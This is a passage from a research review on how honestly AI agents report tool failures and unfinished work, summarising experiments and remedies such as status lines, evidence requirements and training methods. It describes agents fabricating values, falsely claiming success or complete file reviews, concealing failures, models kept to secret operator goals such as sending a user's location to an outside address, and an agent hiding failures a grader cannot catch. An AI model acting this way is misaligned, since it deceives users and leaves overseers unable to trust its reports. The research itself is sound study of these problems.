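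Locating a disturbance falls well short of reporting that something is wrong. In the test by Rubin and colleagues, the model had to choose one of the nine sentences and could not answer that nothing was wrong, so the test cannot measure a false-alarm rate. The injections were also four times as large as the activations they disturbed. In a deployed system, a corrupted value may be far smaller and may occur at any layer, and nobody will have told the model to look for it.

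A server fault may be even harder for a model to notice, because it can leave no sign in the model's activations. This is the case when the server delays a reply, cuts it short on the way to the user, or sends the request to an outdated version of the model. If the server inserts a wrong token into the text as the model writes, the situation resembles Cetoli's benchmark, where models commonly lost track of what they were writing and rarely gave a correct explanation.

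In a direct experiment, researchers would run a model with deliberately damaged weights or on hardware that makes occasional errors, ask it ordinary users' questions, and count how often it reported a problem. They would run a fault-free copy as a control. They could also test a model trained to report alterations, like Ferrara's version of Qwen, to see whether training on artificial disturbances carries over to real ones. The comparison should also include a probe that reads the same activations, because it may give a better warning than the model does and is easier to keep separate from the fault.

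## Experiments that compare an agent's report with what it did

The software that runs an agent can save every tool call and its result, along with the final state of the files or databases the agent worked on. Researchers can then compare the agent's account with this record. They don't need access to the model's activations, so they can test commercial models in the products people use.

In most of these experiments, researchers give an agent a task, save a record of the run, and collect the work report, which is the agent's closing account of what it did. They then use the record to determine what happened, and classify the report. Ordinary software can often determine what happened, for example by checking whether a file's contents ever reached the model. Deciding what a report claims usually takes a person or another language model, which adds some error.

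Researchers look for two kinds of false report. An overclaim is a statement contradicted by the record of the agent's actions, such as a claim to have read a file it never opened. A false success is a claim that a task is complete when the final state shows otherwise, such as a claim to have cancelled an order that is still in the shop's database. An agent that cancels the wrong order by mistake may report a false success without misdescribing any of its actions. Overclaims are more direct evidence about reporting, because the information that contradicts them was usually in the text the model was processing when it wrote the report.

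### Tool failures with no way round them

The "#Zx!!" example comes from an experiment by Sethi and colleagues. The experiment isolates what a model says after a tool fails, because retrying the tool returns the same unusable result. They wrote 1,024 queries for 16 fictional company systems, such as banking, stock control and medical results. Each query asks for an exact value that only a tool can supply. Two of the eight types of failure come with an error status, and the other six come with the status "ok".

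Each response receives one of four labels. An honest report says that the lookup failed. An unfaithful refusal withholds the value and gives a false reason. A hedged response gives a value but warns that it may be wrong. A fabrication gives a value without a warning, whether the model invented the value or copied the unusable content, such as "#Zx!!".

Sethi and colleagues count unfaithful refusals and fabrications as dishonest. "Dishonest" here describes the effect on the user, regardless of intent. Only one of 5,111 responses received the hedging label.

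The table gives the share of dishonest responses to the 688 queries within the tools' scope, under each of two prompts. The neutral prompt only sets the task, and the deployment prompt adds an instruction to base the answer on the value the tool returns.

| What the tool returned | Status | Neutral prompt | Deployment prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value replaced by "[REDACTED]" | ok | 30.2% | 45.3% |
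| Corrupted value | ok | 16.3% | 23.3% |
| Outdated or unavailable value | ok | 7.0% | 18.6% |
| Reply without the needed field | ok | 11.6% | 14.0% |
| Empty result | ok | 5.8% | 8.1% |
| Reply cut off before the value | ok | 8.1% | 3.5% |
| Server error | error | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Timeout | error | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| All 688 queries | | 10.2% | 14.1% |

Under the deployment prompt, none of the 172 responses to an announced error was dishonest, which is consistent with a true dishonesty rate of up to about 1.7%. Among failures without an announced error, the model misled users most often when something else appeared in place of the expected value.

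The prompts in commercial software do not prevent dishonest reports. Sethi and colleagues examined nine widely used agent frameworks, and none of their prompts told the model what to do when a tool fails. With the prompt from one of them, CrewAI, 24.7% of responses were dishonest, although that test used a slightly different procedure.

Besides Gemini 2.5 Flash, the researchers tested three other models from 2025 on part of the experiment: Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Switching from the neutral prompt to the deployment prompt raised the fabrication rate by 17.5 percentage points in Flash-Lite, 6.2 in gpt-oss-120b and 15.3 in gpt-oss-20b. An instruction to verify the tool's result lowered the rate in all three, though the reduction was statistically significant in only two. The smaller models fabricated more often, so newer and more capable models may do better on this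 test.

### A status line before the answer

Adding a short instruction to the prompt reduced the number of dishonest responses from 97 to 6 out of 688, or from 14.10% to 0.87%. The instruction required the model to begin with a line giving the retrieval status as "OK" or "FAILED", and to choose "FAILED" whenever the tool had not returned a usable value.

Telling the model to verify the result, without giving it a failure status to declare, reduced the rate only to 6.54%. Sethi and colleagues conclude that the model needs an explicit alternative to answering. The status line also worked when they added it to the prompts of three commercial frameworks, although the improvement was smaller. For CrewAI, the rate fell from 28.3% to 6.1% on the eight systems in that comparison.

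Ordinary software can also search the line for the word "FAILED" and display a warning, whatever the model writes afterwards. At least 99.7% of the responses that declared a failure were also honest in the text that followed.

Every tool call in the experiment failed, so it gives no false-alarm rate and cannot show how good an alarm this would be. The researchers also did not include the status line in their comparison with the three other models.

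### Announced failures and failures the agent must infer

An agent only has to pass on the error message when a tool returns one, but if the tool fails and still returns the status "ok", the agent has to infer the failure by comparing the result with what it should look like. This is easy for garbled output such as "#Zx!!", harder for a list with a missing item, and impossible for a wrong balance that looks normal if the agent has nothing to compare it with.

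In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) tested this contrast in longer tasks, such as booking travel and managing files. Software introduced one fault into each faulty run. Some faults produced an explicit error, while others changed a result's content but kept its form, for example by raising or lowering a number by 20% to 60%. Another model, which was not told whether there had been a fault, judged whether the agent treated the result as a problem. The main analysis covers six models.

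| Tool result | Agent treated it as a problem | d′ compared with sound results |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | 91.3% | 2.0 |
| Plausible but wrong value | 58.8% | 0.8 |
| Sound result | 26.8% | n/a |

The d′ values are calculated from Kraishan's percentages, assuming the scores follow bell curves of equal width. When the wrong values were plausible, the agents did about as well as the weak detector described earlier, and a user could learn almost nothing from that detector's silence. The 58.8% alone overstates the agents' ability because they also objected to more than a quarter of sound results. These figures are approximate, since the model that judged the reactions agreed with a human coder on 86% of a sample.

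Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave agents real files, databases and a local web server, and ran 2,100 tests with faults. Tool results that were incomplete but looked normal led to a wrong or unsupported answer in 38.3% of runs, compared with 15.3% when the operating system refused access to a file. In one run, a file-reading tool returned half the rows of a table, and the agent reported their sum, $32,000, as the total revenue, which was actually $48,750. Agents rarely questioned such results. In 91% of the runs with incomplete or malformed data, they repeated the faulty call at most once.

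In Kaynar and colleagues' experiment, 6% to 15% of runs with an announced error ended in fabrication, depending on the error, while Sethi and colleagues found none under their deployment prompt. The tasks may explain part of the difference. Kaynar and colleagues gave agents another route to every answer, so an agent could get around the announced error and then make an ordinary mistake, which also counted as fabrication. They conclude that the type of fault matters more than the choice of model, but neither explains much of the variation in whether a run ended in fabrication. The type of fault accounted for about 6% of it and the model for about 4%.

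Pressure from the user can also make an agent misreport an announced failure. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) showed six models a request and the record of a failed tool call, and human coders checked the replies. Without special instructions, the models falsely claimed success in 22.8% of replies. The rate was 34.0% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 25.0% for GPT-5.6 Terra, both current commercial models.

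Most of these false claims came from two kinds of scenario. Zhu and colleagues first tested three models, including the two just named. When the user forced a choice between answers, the models falsely claimed success in 85.0% of their replies. These scenarios made up a fifth of the test but produced about three fifths of the three models' false claims. Most of the rest came from scenarios in which the user asked the agent to conceal the failure. With neutral requests the rate was near zero, which agrees with the result of Sethi and colleagues. But the tasks also differed between kinds of pressure, so the wording of the requests may not explain the whole difference.

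Zhu and colleagues also tried a fixed format with separate fields for status, evidence, limitation and next action. It cut false claims of success to 0.8%, compared with 9.3% for a general instruction to be transparent, and more of the replies were useful. Like the status line, the format makes the model state whether the work succeeded. The evidence has the same gap, because Zhu and colleagues did not test the format on tools that worked.

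A vaguer request to check results may achieve nothing. Kraishan told two models to consider after every tool call whether the result was what they expected, and their detection of plausible wrong values stayed at about 60%. An instruction to verify worked better for Sethi and colleagues, but most of the broken results in their tests were visibly broken. An agent can't recognise an altered number if nothing else in the task conflicts with it.

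It is unclear whether reasoning helps. Kraishan compared three reasoning models with closely related models that did not reason at length, and found that the reasoning models treated faulty results as a problem 9.3 percentage points less often. Kaynar and colleagues removed the written reasoning from their agents and found that fabrication rose by 8.3 points. Both findings could hold, because the first study measures how a model reacts to a single result and the second measures whether the final answer is true.

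Developers can also make the inference unnecessary. Sethi and colleagues suggest turning unannounced failures into announced ones before they reach the model. The short program described earlier, which tests whether a balance is a number, could change the status to "error" when the test fails. This works only if the program has something definite to check. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) points out that a search tool cannot detect its own failure. It returns the best documents it has, and someone has to predict whether they contain the answer.

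### Reviews that leave files unread

Agents also misreport their work when all their tools function. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review large collections of files. Their test, OverclaimBench, consisted of a security audit, an infrastructure review, a check before a software release, a review of mathematical proofs, and planning a team's work from its backlog. Each of the five tasks involved 100 to 519 files, and the prompt asked the agent to say how it had scoped its review. The eight proprietary models ran in their makers' command-line products, and each task's files together fit within the amount of text these models can process at once.

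The researchers counted a file as "touched" if the agent or one of its subagents (helper agents it can delegate work to) had received at least one line from it that appeared nowhere else. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file untouched. A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, then classified the reports from these incomplete runs by whether the agent admitted the gap, did not mention it, or falsely claimed a complete review. Smyth and colleagues call the last two outcomes misleading. These outcomes made up 80.4% of incomplete runs, or 54.6% of all runs.

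| Model | Touched every file | Incomplete: admitted | Incomplete: not mentioned | Incomplete: false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39.0% | 41.0% | 0.0% | 59.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40.0% | 35.0% | 13.3% | 51.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47.0% | 24.5% | 1.9% | 73.6% |
| Grok 4.6 | 18.0% | 24.4% | 65.9% | 9.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.0% | 17.3% | 18.7% | 64.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.0% | 5.1% | 37.3% | 57.6% |
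| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22.0% | 3.8% | 39.7% | 56.4% |
| All twelve models | 32.1% | 19.6% | 27.5% | 52.8% |

The last three columns are shares of each model's incomplete runs. Misleading reports ranged from 59.0% of those runs for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of the tasks, so its results come from only the other two.

In one extreme case, Claude Sonnet 5 stated that it had read all 240 proof files in full, when it had opened one. In another run of the same task, Claude Opus 5 reported that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line, and called the unread ones "the main gap in what I'm telling you". The models can therefore accurately report that a review was incomplete, but they usually don't.

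### Whether sampling files is a fair way to work

Smyth and colleagues count a run as an overclaim only if the agent reported reading files in full, left at least one of those files untouched, and did not disclose the gap elsewhere in the report. Their definition does not penalise leaving files unread in itself, because a careful reviewer with hundreds of files might reasonably sample them or search for warning signs. An agent that sampled the files and said so would count as having admitted the gap.

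The objection is stronger for reports that did not mention a gap. GPT-5.6 Terra wrote in one report that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", which was true, although it had not opened 85 of them. A reader could take this for a complete review, but the report does not claim one. If such reports are not counted as misleading, 52.8% of incomplete runs still produced a report with an explicit false claim, but the ranking of models changes greatly. Grok 4.6 falls from 75.6% misleading to 9.8%, the lowest rate of any model. However, the prompt had asked about the scope of the review, so not mentioning the unread files was at best a poor answer.

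In another respect, the criterion is lenient, because a file counts as touched once the agent has read one line of it. Of the runs that touched every file, 17.8% read less than half of the lines. In another run that touched every file, GPT-5.6 Sol said it had read all 240 proofs when it had received only 57% of their lines, and the test does not count this as an overclaim.

The researchers had the classifying model judge each incomplete run eight times, and it gave the same verdict every time in 91.1% of cases. Most of the disagreements were about whether a report had claimed a complete review or merely failed to mention the gap. The verdicts are therefore consistent, but they could still be wrong. The criterion also doesn't establish why an agent overclaims. The agent might be lying, or it might have run a command to print every file and not noticed that it received only part of the output.

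### What delegation changes

Smyth and colleagues also tested six of the models in 600 runs with instructions to use subagents and 600 with instructions to do all the work alone. Delegation reduced the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195, but 93.8% of the incomplete reviews were misleading when agents delegated, compared with 80.7% when they worked alone.

The researchers conclude that subagents increase coverage without improving honesty. The overall effect was still favourable for users, because fewer reviews were incomplete and misleading reports fell from 276 to 183 of the 600 runs (46.0% to 30.5%). Among incomplete reviews, the share with misleading reports rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. This may partly reflect which reviews remained incomplete, since delegation completed many that would otherwise have had gaps.

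An agent that works alone has a record of the files it opened in the text it has processed, but an agent that delegates work may receive only a summary from its subagent. If the subagent skipped a file, the main agent may then have no record of that when it writes its report. Smyth and colleagues cite Anthropic's admission that Claude Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims to users without verifying them. A developer could address this by having ordinary software attach to the report a list of the files that the agent and its subagents opened.

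### Defects that users would have missed

To test whether these gaps mattered, Smyth and colleagues planted one to four defects in each collection, such as a fraud alarm whose response someone had switched off. They recorded which lines an agent would need to read to identify each defect, and checked that a model could find it when given only the relevant files.

| Report | Planted defects missed |
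|---|---|
| Touched every file | 32.4% |
| Incomplete, not mentioned | 42.0% |
| Incomplete, falsely claimed complete | 58.2% |
| Incomplete, admitted | 76.8% |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that touched every file, mainly because agents reported 83.2% of the defects whose evidence they had fully read and only 1.8% of the others. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed the most, partly because many of them were doing the proof review, where defects were hard to find. But readers of their reports knew that someone still had to check the remaining files. Even a true claim to have covered every file gave limited assurance, since agents that made one still missed about a third of the defects.

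### Claims of success checked against the final state

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied false success in existing records of two benchmarks. One, tau2-bench, simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company, and compares the final state of the database with the correct one. Advani collected 9,876 runs by eight models, of which 1,730 had failed. He used word patterns to label closing messages that asserted success, such as "has been processed", or admitted failure. A human coder agreed with 91.5% of these labels in a sample of 200.

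False successes made up 45% to 48% of failures in the airline and shop tasks, or about 10% of all runs there, but only 3% of failures in the telecoms tasks. The simulated telecoms customer could check the state of the system independently, which may discourage false claims, but with one such domain and 15 false successes, other differences could explain the result. The share also varied by model, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, whose written reasoning tended to contain arguments that the action must have worked instead of checks on whether it had.

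The other benchmark, AppWorld, sets tasks in simulated personal apps, such as making a payment or changing a playlist. Agents finish by writing "success" or "fail" in a status field, so nobody has to interpret their wording. Advani used the two agent designs that sometimes wrote "fail". When these agents failed a task and recorded a status, they wrote "success" 75.8% of the time. The models, which include GPT-4o and Llama 3, are old, so current agents may do much better.

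These agents wrote "success" in the status field 2,014 times, and 1,425 of those entries, about 71%, were false. They wrote "fail" 454 times and were right every time. Like several detectors described earlier, the field was reliable when it indicated a failure but not when it indicated success. The tau2-bench agents failed much less often. If all their successful runs ended with a claim of success, only about 7% of such claims were false. The reliability of a claim of success therefore depends on how often an agent fails as well as on the share of its failures that it conceals.

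### Why model judges miss false success

Many companies use a second language model to judge from an agent's record whether the task succeeded. Advani tested five such judges with several prompts on tau2-bench. The best reached an AUROC of 0.64 at separating false successes from true ones. Giving the judges the full task specification, including the expected actions, did not raise the top score.

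The agent's closing message seems to mislead the judges. False and true successes end with the same confident phrases, and judges gave runs with these phrases much higher completion scores than runs in which the agent admitted failing. This is partly reasonable because an admission is good evidence of failure, but it does little to help judges distinguish between runs that both end confidently. When Advani removed the closing message, four of the five judges improved, some only slightly. The judges included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and o3-mini, and stronger ones may do better.

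A much simpler detector did better than any of them. Advani trained a small statistical model on the words and word pairs in runs already labelled as true or false successes. On tasks absent from its training data, it had an AUROC of 0.83. When the detector was trained on airline tasks and tested on shop tasks, or the reverse, its AUROC was about 0.69. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples each of true and false successes from the new setting raised one version to around 0.8.

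Advani's practical comparison of the two methods overstates the difference between them. He reports that if each method flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, the detector would find 72% of false successes and the best judge 13%. But the accompanying figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the runs in the detector's test and about 45% in the judge's. With that many false successes, even a perfect judge could find only about 22% of them by flagging a tenth of the runs. If both methods faced new tasks with 7% false successes, the AUROC values suggest that the detector would find roughly 45% of them and the judge roughly 20%, assuming that each method's scores for false successes and for other runs follow bell curves of equal width. The detector would still be clearly better, and it is thousands of times faster.

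On AppWorld, Advani trained detectors only on the sequence of calls to the apps. Agents that falsely reported success had mostly looked things up, such as by repeatedly requesting a list of payments, while agents that admitted failure had often tried several times to change something. The best detector had an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.54 for the best judge.

This result is of limited use because every run in the comparison had failed. The detector separated failures that the agent concealed from failures it admitted, which the status field already does perfectly. A user needs to separate false claims of success from true ones, and the AppWorld test does not measure that. Still, the pattern suggests a simple check. If a task requires an order and the record contains no call that places one, ordinary software can reject the claim of success without reading the agent's report.

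### Making the agent look before it claims

Developers can also require evidence before they accept a model's claim that it has finished a task. In *Done Is Not Correct*, Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G (2026) had four models write code that builds mechanical parts, such as a flange with a ring of bolt holes. Software measured each part exactly and compared it with the specification. When the models wrote the code in a single attempt, 14.1% of attempts produced a part that looked valid and that the model declared finished, but that failed at least one requirement.

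In a second condition, the models received measurements of their parts and could revise the parts. The software would not accept "done" until the model had received measurements of its final version, but it never indicated whether the part was correct. The share of attempts that were silently wrong fell to 3.2%, and the share of completion claims that were true rose from 64% to 96%.

A further test separated the two changes by keeping the measurements but removing the rule that the model must see them before claiming completion. Without the rule, 14 of 156 attempts were silently wrong, compared with 5 of 156 with it. Making the measurements available was therefore less effective than ensuring that the model saw them before reporting. The test used only 13 tasks, one of which had an ambiguous specification, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

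This remedy requires a measurement relevant to the claim. Software can measure a part's diameter, but no comparable measurement exists for a contract summary or diet advice.

### From staged tasks to everyday use

The overall rates in these experiments depend heavily on the mix of failures that researchers chose. In the test by Sethi and colleagues, three quarters of the failures were unannounced. Under the deployment prompt, the model responded dishonestly to 18.8% of these, which amounts to 14.1% of all failures. Iannillo and colleagues found that roughly 19% of reported tool problems were unannounced. With that share, the same model would mislead users in about 3.6% of all failures. Unannounced problems are probably underreported, so the true rate could be between 3.6% and 14.1% or outside that range.

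Researchers also choose tasks that produce the behaviour they want to study. Smyth and colleagues say that simpler collections of files did not reliably lead to overclaiming, so they used large collections with evidence spread across many files. The overclaiming rates they report are for long, tedious reviews and may be much too high for a request to check three documents. The results of Zhu and colleagues do not show how often real users press an agent for an answer it does not have.

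Experiments usually stage faults by inserting them directly into the text the agent receives. In deployment, information can also be lost before it reaches the agent. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of the ToolUniverse tool collection, therefore compares each tool's original output with what the connecting software passes on and with the agent's response. If the software drops a warning or the second page of results, an agent can accurately report everything it received and still mislead the user.

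Agents may also behave differently if they recognise a test. Smyth and colleagues therefore avoided test-like wording in their prompts. They note that the measured rates are too low if agents overclaim more when they believe nobody is watching. Inaccurate reports also appear in records of real coding sessions. How often they occur there depends on what people ask agents to do and how often the work goes wrong, so measuring the rate requires records of actual use.

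## Experiments that train models to admit failure

Prompts and output formats can change what a model reports during a single task, while training changes the model itself. Much of this training is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and software adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers largely train reasoning models with scores that depend only on whether the result is correct.

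A score of this kind gives a model no direct reason to admit failure, because a wrong answer earns nothing with or without an admission. Smyth and colleagues suggest that some training may discourage admissions, if graders give lower ratings to reports that disclose a gap than to reports that claim completeness. And if the training tasks are so easy that the model always finishes them, its claims of completion are always true, and training doesn't teach it to claim completion only when it has finished. They offer this as a possible explanation for overclaiming and did not test it.

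### Twenty retrainings of one model

In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to failure disclosure when the reward does not depend on it. Their main task was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine four numbers, using each once, to reach a target. For example, 2, 3, 7 and 8 make 24 as (8 − 2) × (7 − 3). Software can check any answer exactly.

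The researchers started with Qwen2.5 1.5B, a small open model. They first trained it on 865 correct solutions and 135 failed searches that ended with an accurate admission of failure. They then ran the same reinforcement learning procedure 20 times from this starting point, rewarding only correct solutions. The runs differed in the order of the puzzles and in the random choices the model made while writing.

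After 300 training steps, each of the 20 models attempted the same 20 puzzles 24 times. Software searched the failed attempts for admissions of failure, using phrases such as "unable to find", and a human reader agreed with its labels in 80 of 97 cases. The models solved between 34.0% and 49.0% of the puzzles and admitted between 25.7% and 90.3% of their failures. The standard deviation of the admission rate was 3.9 times that of accuracy, and the correlation between the two was close to zero.

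The researchers had chosen the 20 puzzles because the starting model failed them and disclosed the failure, but the spread was just as wide on 80 other puzzles. Average disclosure fell only slightly, from 67.7% before reinforcement learning to 62.8% after it. Ten models ended above the starting rate and ten below it. Disclosure drifted in both directions during training, so the training did not consistently teach concealment.

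According to a separate set of labels, the 20 models admitted between 37% and 91% of their failures, depending on the model, while only 1.5% of correct answers appeared to contain an admission. A user could therefore treat an admission as a fairly dependable warning. The absence of an admission was much less informative for some models than for others. If a model fails 60% of its attempts, an attempt without an admission has about a 12% chance of being a failure if the model admits 91% of its failures, and about a 49% chance if it admits 37%.

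### Other models and tasks

Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment with other models, a different training algorithm called PPO, and the task of finding the shortest path through a grid.

| Model and task | Runs | Solved | Failures admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, Countdown | 20 | 34–49% | 26–90% |
| OLMo 2 1B, Countdown | 20 | 38–49% | 7–90% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, shortest path | 20 | 46–61% | 0–99% |
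| Qwen2.5 7B, Countdown | 19 | 15–56% | 0–77% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, Countdown, prompted to report | 8 | 30–62% | 6–63% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, Countdown, PPO | 8 | 23–26% | 67–81% |

The evidence that disclosure is less stable than accuracy is clearest in the models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. In the larger models, accuracy also varied a great deal. The researchers did not train the 32B model on examples of admissions, but asked for reports in the prompt instead. Its results suggest that the instability does not depend on first teaching a model a particular form of admission. Its 6% to 63% range comes from a conservative word search, and a calibrated estimate based on reading the responses puts the range at 17% to 100%.

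PPO produced a much narrower range, and small tests of Google's Gemma 2 and Microsoft's Phi-4 did not show the same large spread. Controlled puzzles also do not show how common the problem is in commercial models, whose training includes many more stages.

### Rounding errors and chance

Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. To test whether such differences matter, Feng and colleagues kept the training data and random seed fixed and changed only how the software split each batch of 32 attempts for processing. They tried six mathematically equivalent splits. Disclosure nevertheless ended between 18.6% and 84.8%, while accuracy stayed between 32.7% and 46.3%. Five repetitions with an unchanged setup gave bit-for-bit identical results. In another comparison, changing the graphics processor moved disclosure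 from 78.7% to 20.4% at similar accuracy.

Models can also diverge late in training. The researchers saved the complete state of one run at step 150 and continued it ten times on the same puzzles in the same order, changing only the random choices in the model's attempts. By step 300, the ten continuations admitted between 11% and 88% of their failures. This was the widest range in eight such tests, four of which tracked a neutral phrase instead of an admission. The median standard deviation across the eight tests was 10 percentage points.

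A developer who measures disclosure halfway through training learns little about the finished model, because the ranking of the original 20 runs at step 150 barely predicted their ranking at step 300. The effect of longer training is also unclear. In three 1.5B runs that continued to step 600, the main measure detected almost no admissions, but a broader one detected them in 10% to 22% of failures. Five 7B runs still ranged from 0% to 92%.

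### Checking, starting and finishing an admission

Feng and colleagues found that a model can fail to disclose an error at several stages: checking its answer, reaching a point where a report could begin, starting the report, and completing the admission. In a separate task with number grids, models rarely checked their answers until the researchers added examples of checking to the training data.

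In Countdown, the models usually reached a point where they could have begun to admit failure, but often did not. In the examples they had learned from, the admission starts a new paragraph, so the researchers stopped failed attempts after the last calculation and inserted a paragraph break before letting the models continue. Average disclosure in the main setup rose from 71% to 83%, and its standard deviation across models fell from 15.6 to 6.9 percentage points. Letting the models continue from the same place without a break had a much smaller effect.

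Adding a message that a verifier had rejected the model's attempt did not make disclosure more consistent, and in the main setup it did not clearly increase disclosure. Supplying the first two words of an admission raised disclosure by 14 percentage points over the paragraph break alone. A model can therefore have evidence of a failure in the text it is processing and still not report it. This does not establish that silent models had recognised their errors on their own, because an inserted verdict may affect a model differently from a conclusion it reached itself.

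A control experiment shows that the instability is not specific to failure. The researchers put "Thanks for the question." in half of the training examples, with no cue for when to use it. After reinforcement learning, the phrase appeared in 0% to 90% of responses, depending on the run. They then gave the phrase a clear cue by adding a marker, A or B, to every prompt and using the phrase only with A. At step 300, although the training did not reward following this rule, 19 of 20 models followed it perfectly and the other was right 99.3% of the time.

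Rewarding whole responses may also work against admissions. Admissions occur mostly in failed attempts, which score below successful attempts at the same puzzle, so training makes everything in them less likely, including the admission. When the researchers protected the admission from this effect, disclosure rose by 19 percentage points in a pilot with three pairs of runs, but three larger experiments found no clear increase. Runs still varied when the researchers removed the effect entirely.

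### A penalty for drifting from the starting model

The remedy that Feng and colleagues propose is to discourage the model from changing how it responds when it fails. For every token of a failed attempt in the correct format, the software compares the probability that the current model gives the token with the probability that the starting model gave it. The penalty for each token is proportional to

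β × (eʳ − r − 1), where r = ln(starting probability ÷ current probability).

The researchers set the weight β to 0.04. The expression in brackets is zero when the two probabilities are equal, about 0.31 if the token has become half as likely, and about 0.19 if it has become twice as likely. Successful attempts carry no penalty, so training can still change how the model solves puzzles.

In the main Countdown experiment, the penalty cut the standard deviation of disclosure from 18.9 to 8.9 percentage points, while the share of puzzles solved fell by 6 points. On the shortest-path task, it cut the variation by about 70%, and accuracy fell by 8 points. Part of the Countdown effect came from slower learning. Earlier versions of the unpenalised models that were about as accurate as the penalised ones had a standard deviation of 13.9 points.

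The 7B model did better. Over 19 pairs of runs, the standard deviation fell from 28.1 to 9.0 points, average disclosure rose from 32% to 80%, and accuracy rose by 7 points. False claims of success fell from 27% to 14% of failures. This is one model on one task, so the researchers do not conclude that the penalty has no drawbacks at larger scales.

Applying the penalty only to the admission at the end of the response, which would presumably interfere less with learning, had no clear effect, perhaps because it covered so few tokens. Applying it only to the failed reasoning gave most of the stability but caused the full loss of accuracy. The penalty also preserves whatever the starting model does, so it would tend to preserve concealment if that model usually conceals its failures.

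Developers can reward a model directly for admitting failure. Feng and colleagues found that, in programming tasks, this can increase or restore reporting while the model still sometimes reports its failures. Once the model has stopped reporting altogether, the reward has nothing to reinforce.

### Training on small admissions

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2026) used examples instead of rewards to teach a model to admit false answers. Their method, self-report fine-tuning (SRFT), used 385 school-level questions, each with one true and one false answer, which made 770 short conversations. In each, the model answers a question, the user asks whether the answer was true, and the model correctly says whether it was. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on both the answer and the follow-up reply, so it learned to give false answers as well as to admit them.

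The researchers then tested whether the model would admit to having a secret objective. In each of four long tasks, the operator's instructions included an objective that the model had to keep confidential, such as booking only American Airlines flights despite their higher cost or sending the user's location to an outside address. Afterwards, the researchers asked the model directly whether it had hidden goals.

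They scored the answers with F1, which combines the hit rate with the share of alarms that are true:

F1 = 2 × hit rate × share true ÷ (hit rate + share true).

The original GPT-4.1 never admitted a hidden goal and scored 0. After SRFT it scored 0.98, with false admissions in at most 1% of control runs. Under further questioning, it revealed 28% to 100% of the goal's details, depending on the task, compared with none before training. Training on trivia therefore changed the model's answers in very different tasks. However, GPT-4.1 is a 2025 model, and its complete denial may be unusual, since Claude Sonnet 4 disclosed up to 40% of the details without such training.

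Two variations help explain what the model learned. In the first, the researchers supplied the false answers and trained GPT-4.1 only to admit them, not to produce them. The model then revealed no details of the hidden objectives. One explanation they offer is that a model that already admits such errors has little to learn from the examples, while one that is also learning to give false answers needs the training in admitting them to stay honest.

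The second variation used questions so hard that GPT-4.1 got them wrong in all ten attempts, usually with the same answer. When the researchers trained it to call its own answers false and the correct answers true, most of the benefit for hidden objectives disappeared. When they instead trained it to vouch for its wrong answers, much of the benefit returned. SRFT thus seems to strengthen a model's tendency to report what it believes. This kind of honesty would lead a model that believes a false date to confirm it.

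The main reason to be cautious about SRFT as a way to get malfunction reports is that the model did not have to discover anything, because the secret objective was written in its input. Li and colleagues note that SRFT reveals what the model was told to do, whether or not it succeeded. They did not test whether the model would report a corrupted record, an unfinished task or a mistake nobody had asked about. Ferrara's version of Qwen was trained to report changes in its own activations and did learn to detect them, but only the kinds in its training data.

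SRFT also made the model less obedient. When instructions from the operator and the user conflicted, it followed the operator's 61% of the time, down from 72%. Since the operator had demanded secrecy, the model may have made some of its admissions because it was less obedient, not because it was more honest. Li and colleagues think weaker obedience contributed but was probably not the main cause.

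One way to avoid such side effects is to let an unmodified model do the work and have a trained copy answer questions about it. Li and colleagues tried this by showing the SRFT model records of tasks done by the original GPT-4.1. It revealed less than when it reported on its own work, but still far more than the original did. *Split Personality Training* (2026) puts the honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of additional weights, and switches the adapter off while the main model works, so training the reporter cannot change how the main model performs its tasks. The two still share most of their network, so the reporter may well have the same mistaken beliefs as the main model.

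### What a model learns when its reports earn rewards

Researchers disagree about what would happen if developers rewarded honest reports at scale. Some argue that honesty is the easiest policy to learn. A model that has detected that it skipped a file only has to report it, whereas to give a false account, it must invent details that fit the rest of the record. If developers reward the report separately from the task, admitting failure also carries no penalty. Others argue that the model learns to predict what the grader will accept, which matches the truth only where the grader can check.

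*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a formal account of when training is likely to make a model honest. It defines honesty as giving the answers one believes most likely to be true, so a football referee who trusts a mistaken linesman is honest but wrong. Developers usually cannot read a model's beliefs, so they can only reward answers they consider true. This can still favour honesty if the developers' mistakes are random, but if the mistakes follow a pattern the model can learn, it may earn more reward by exploiting them.

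Suppose an agent fails 100 tasks, and the grader recognises 80 of the failures but mistakes the other 20 for successes. The grader awards a point for each report that agrees with its own verdict, so an agent that admits every failure scores 80. That is the best the agent can do if it cannot predict which failures the grader will miss. But if the grader always misses the same kind of failure, such as an altered number in a long table, an agent that conceals only those failures scores 100 and looks perfectly honest to its developer.

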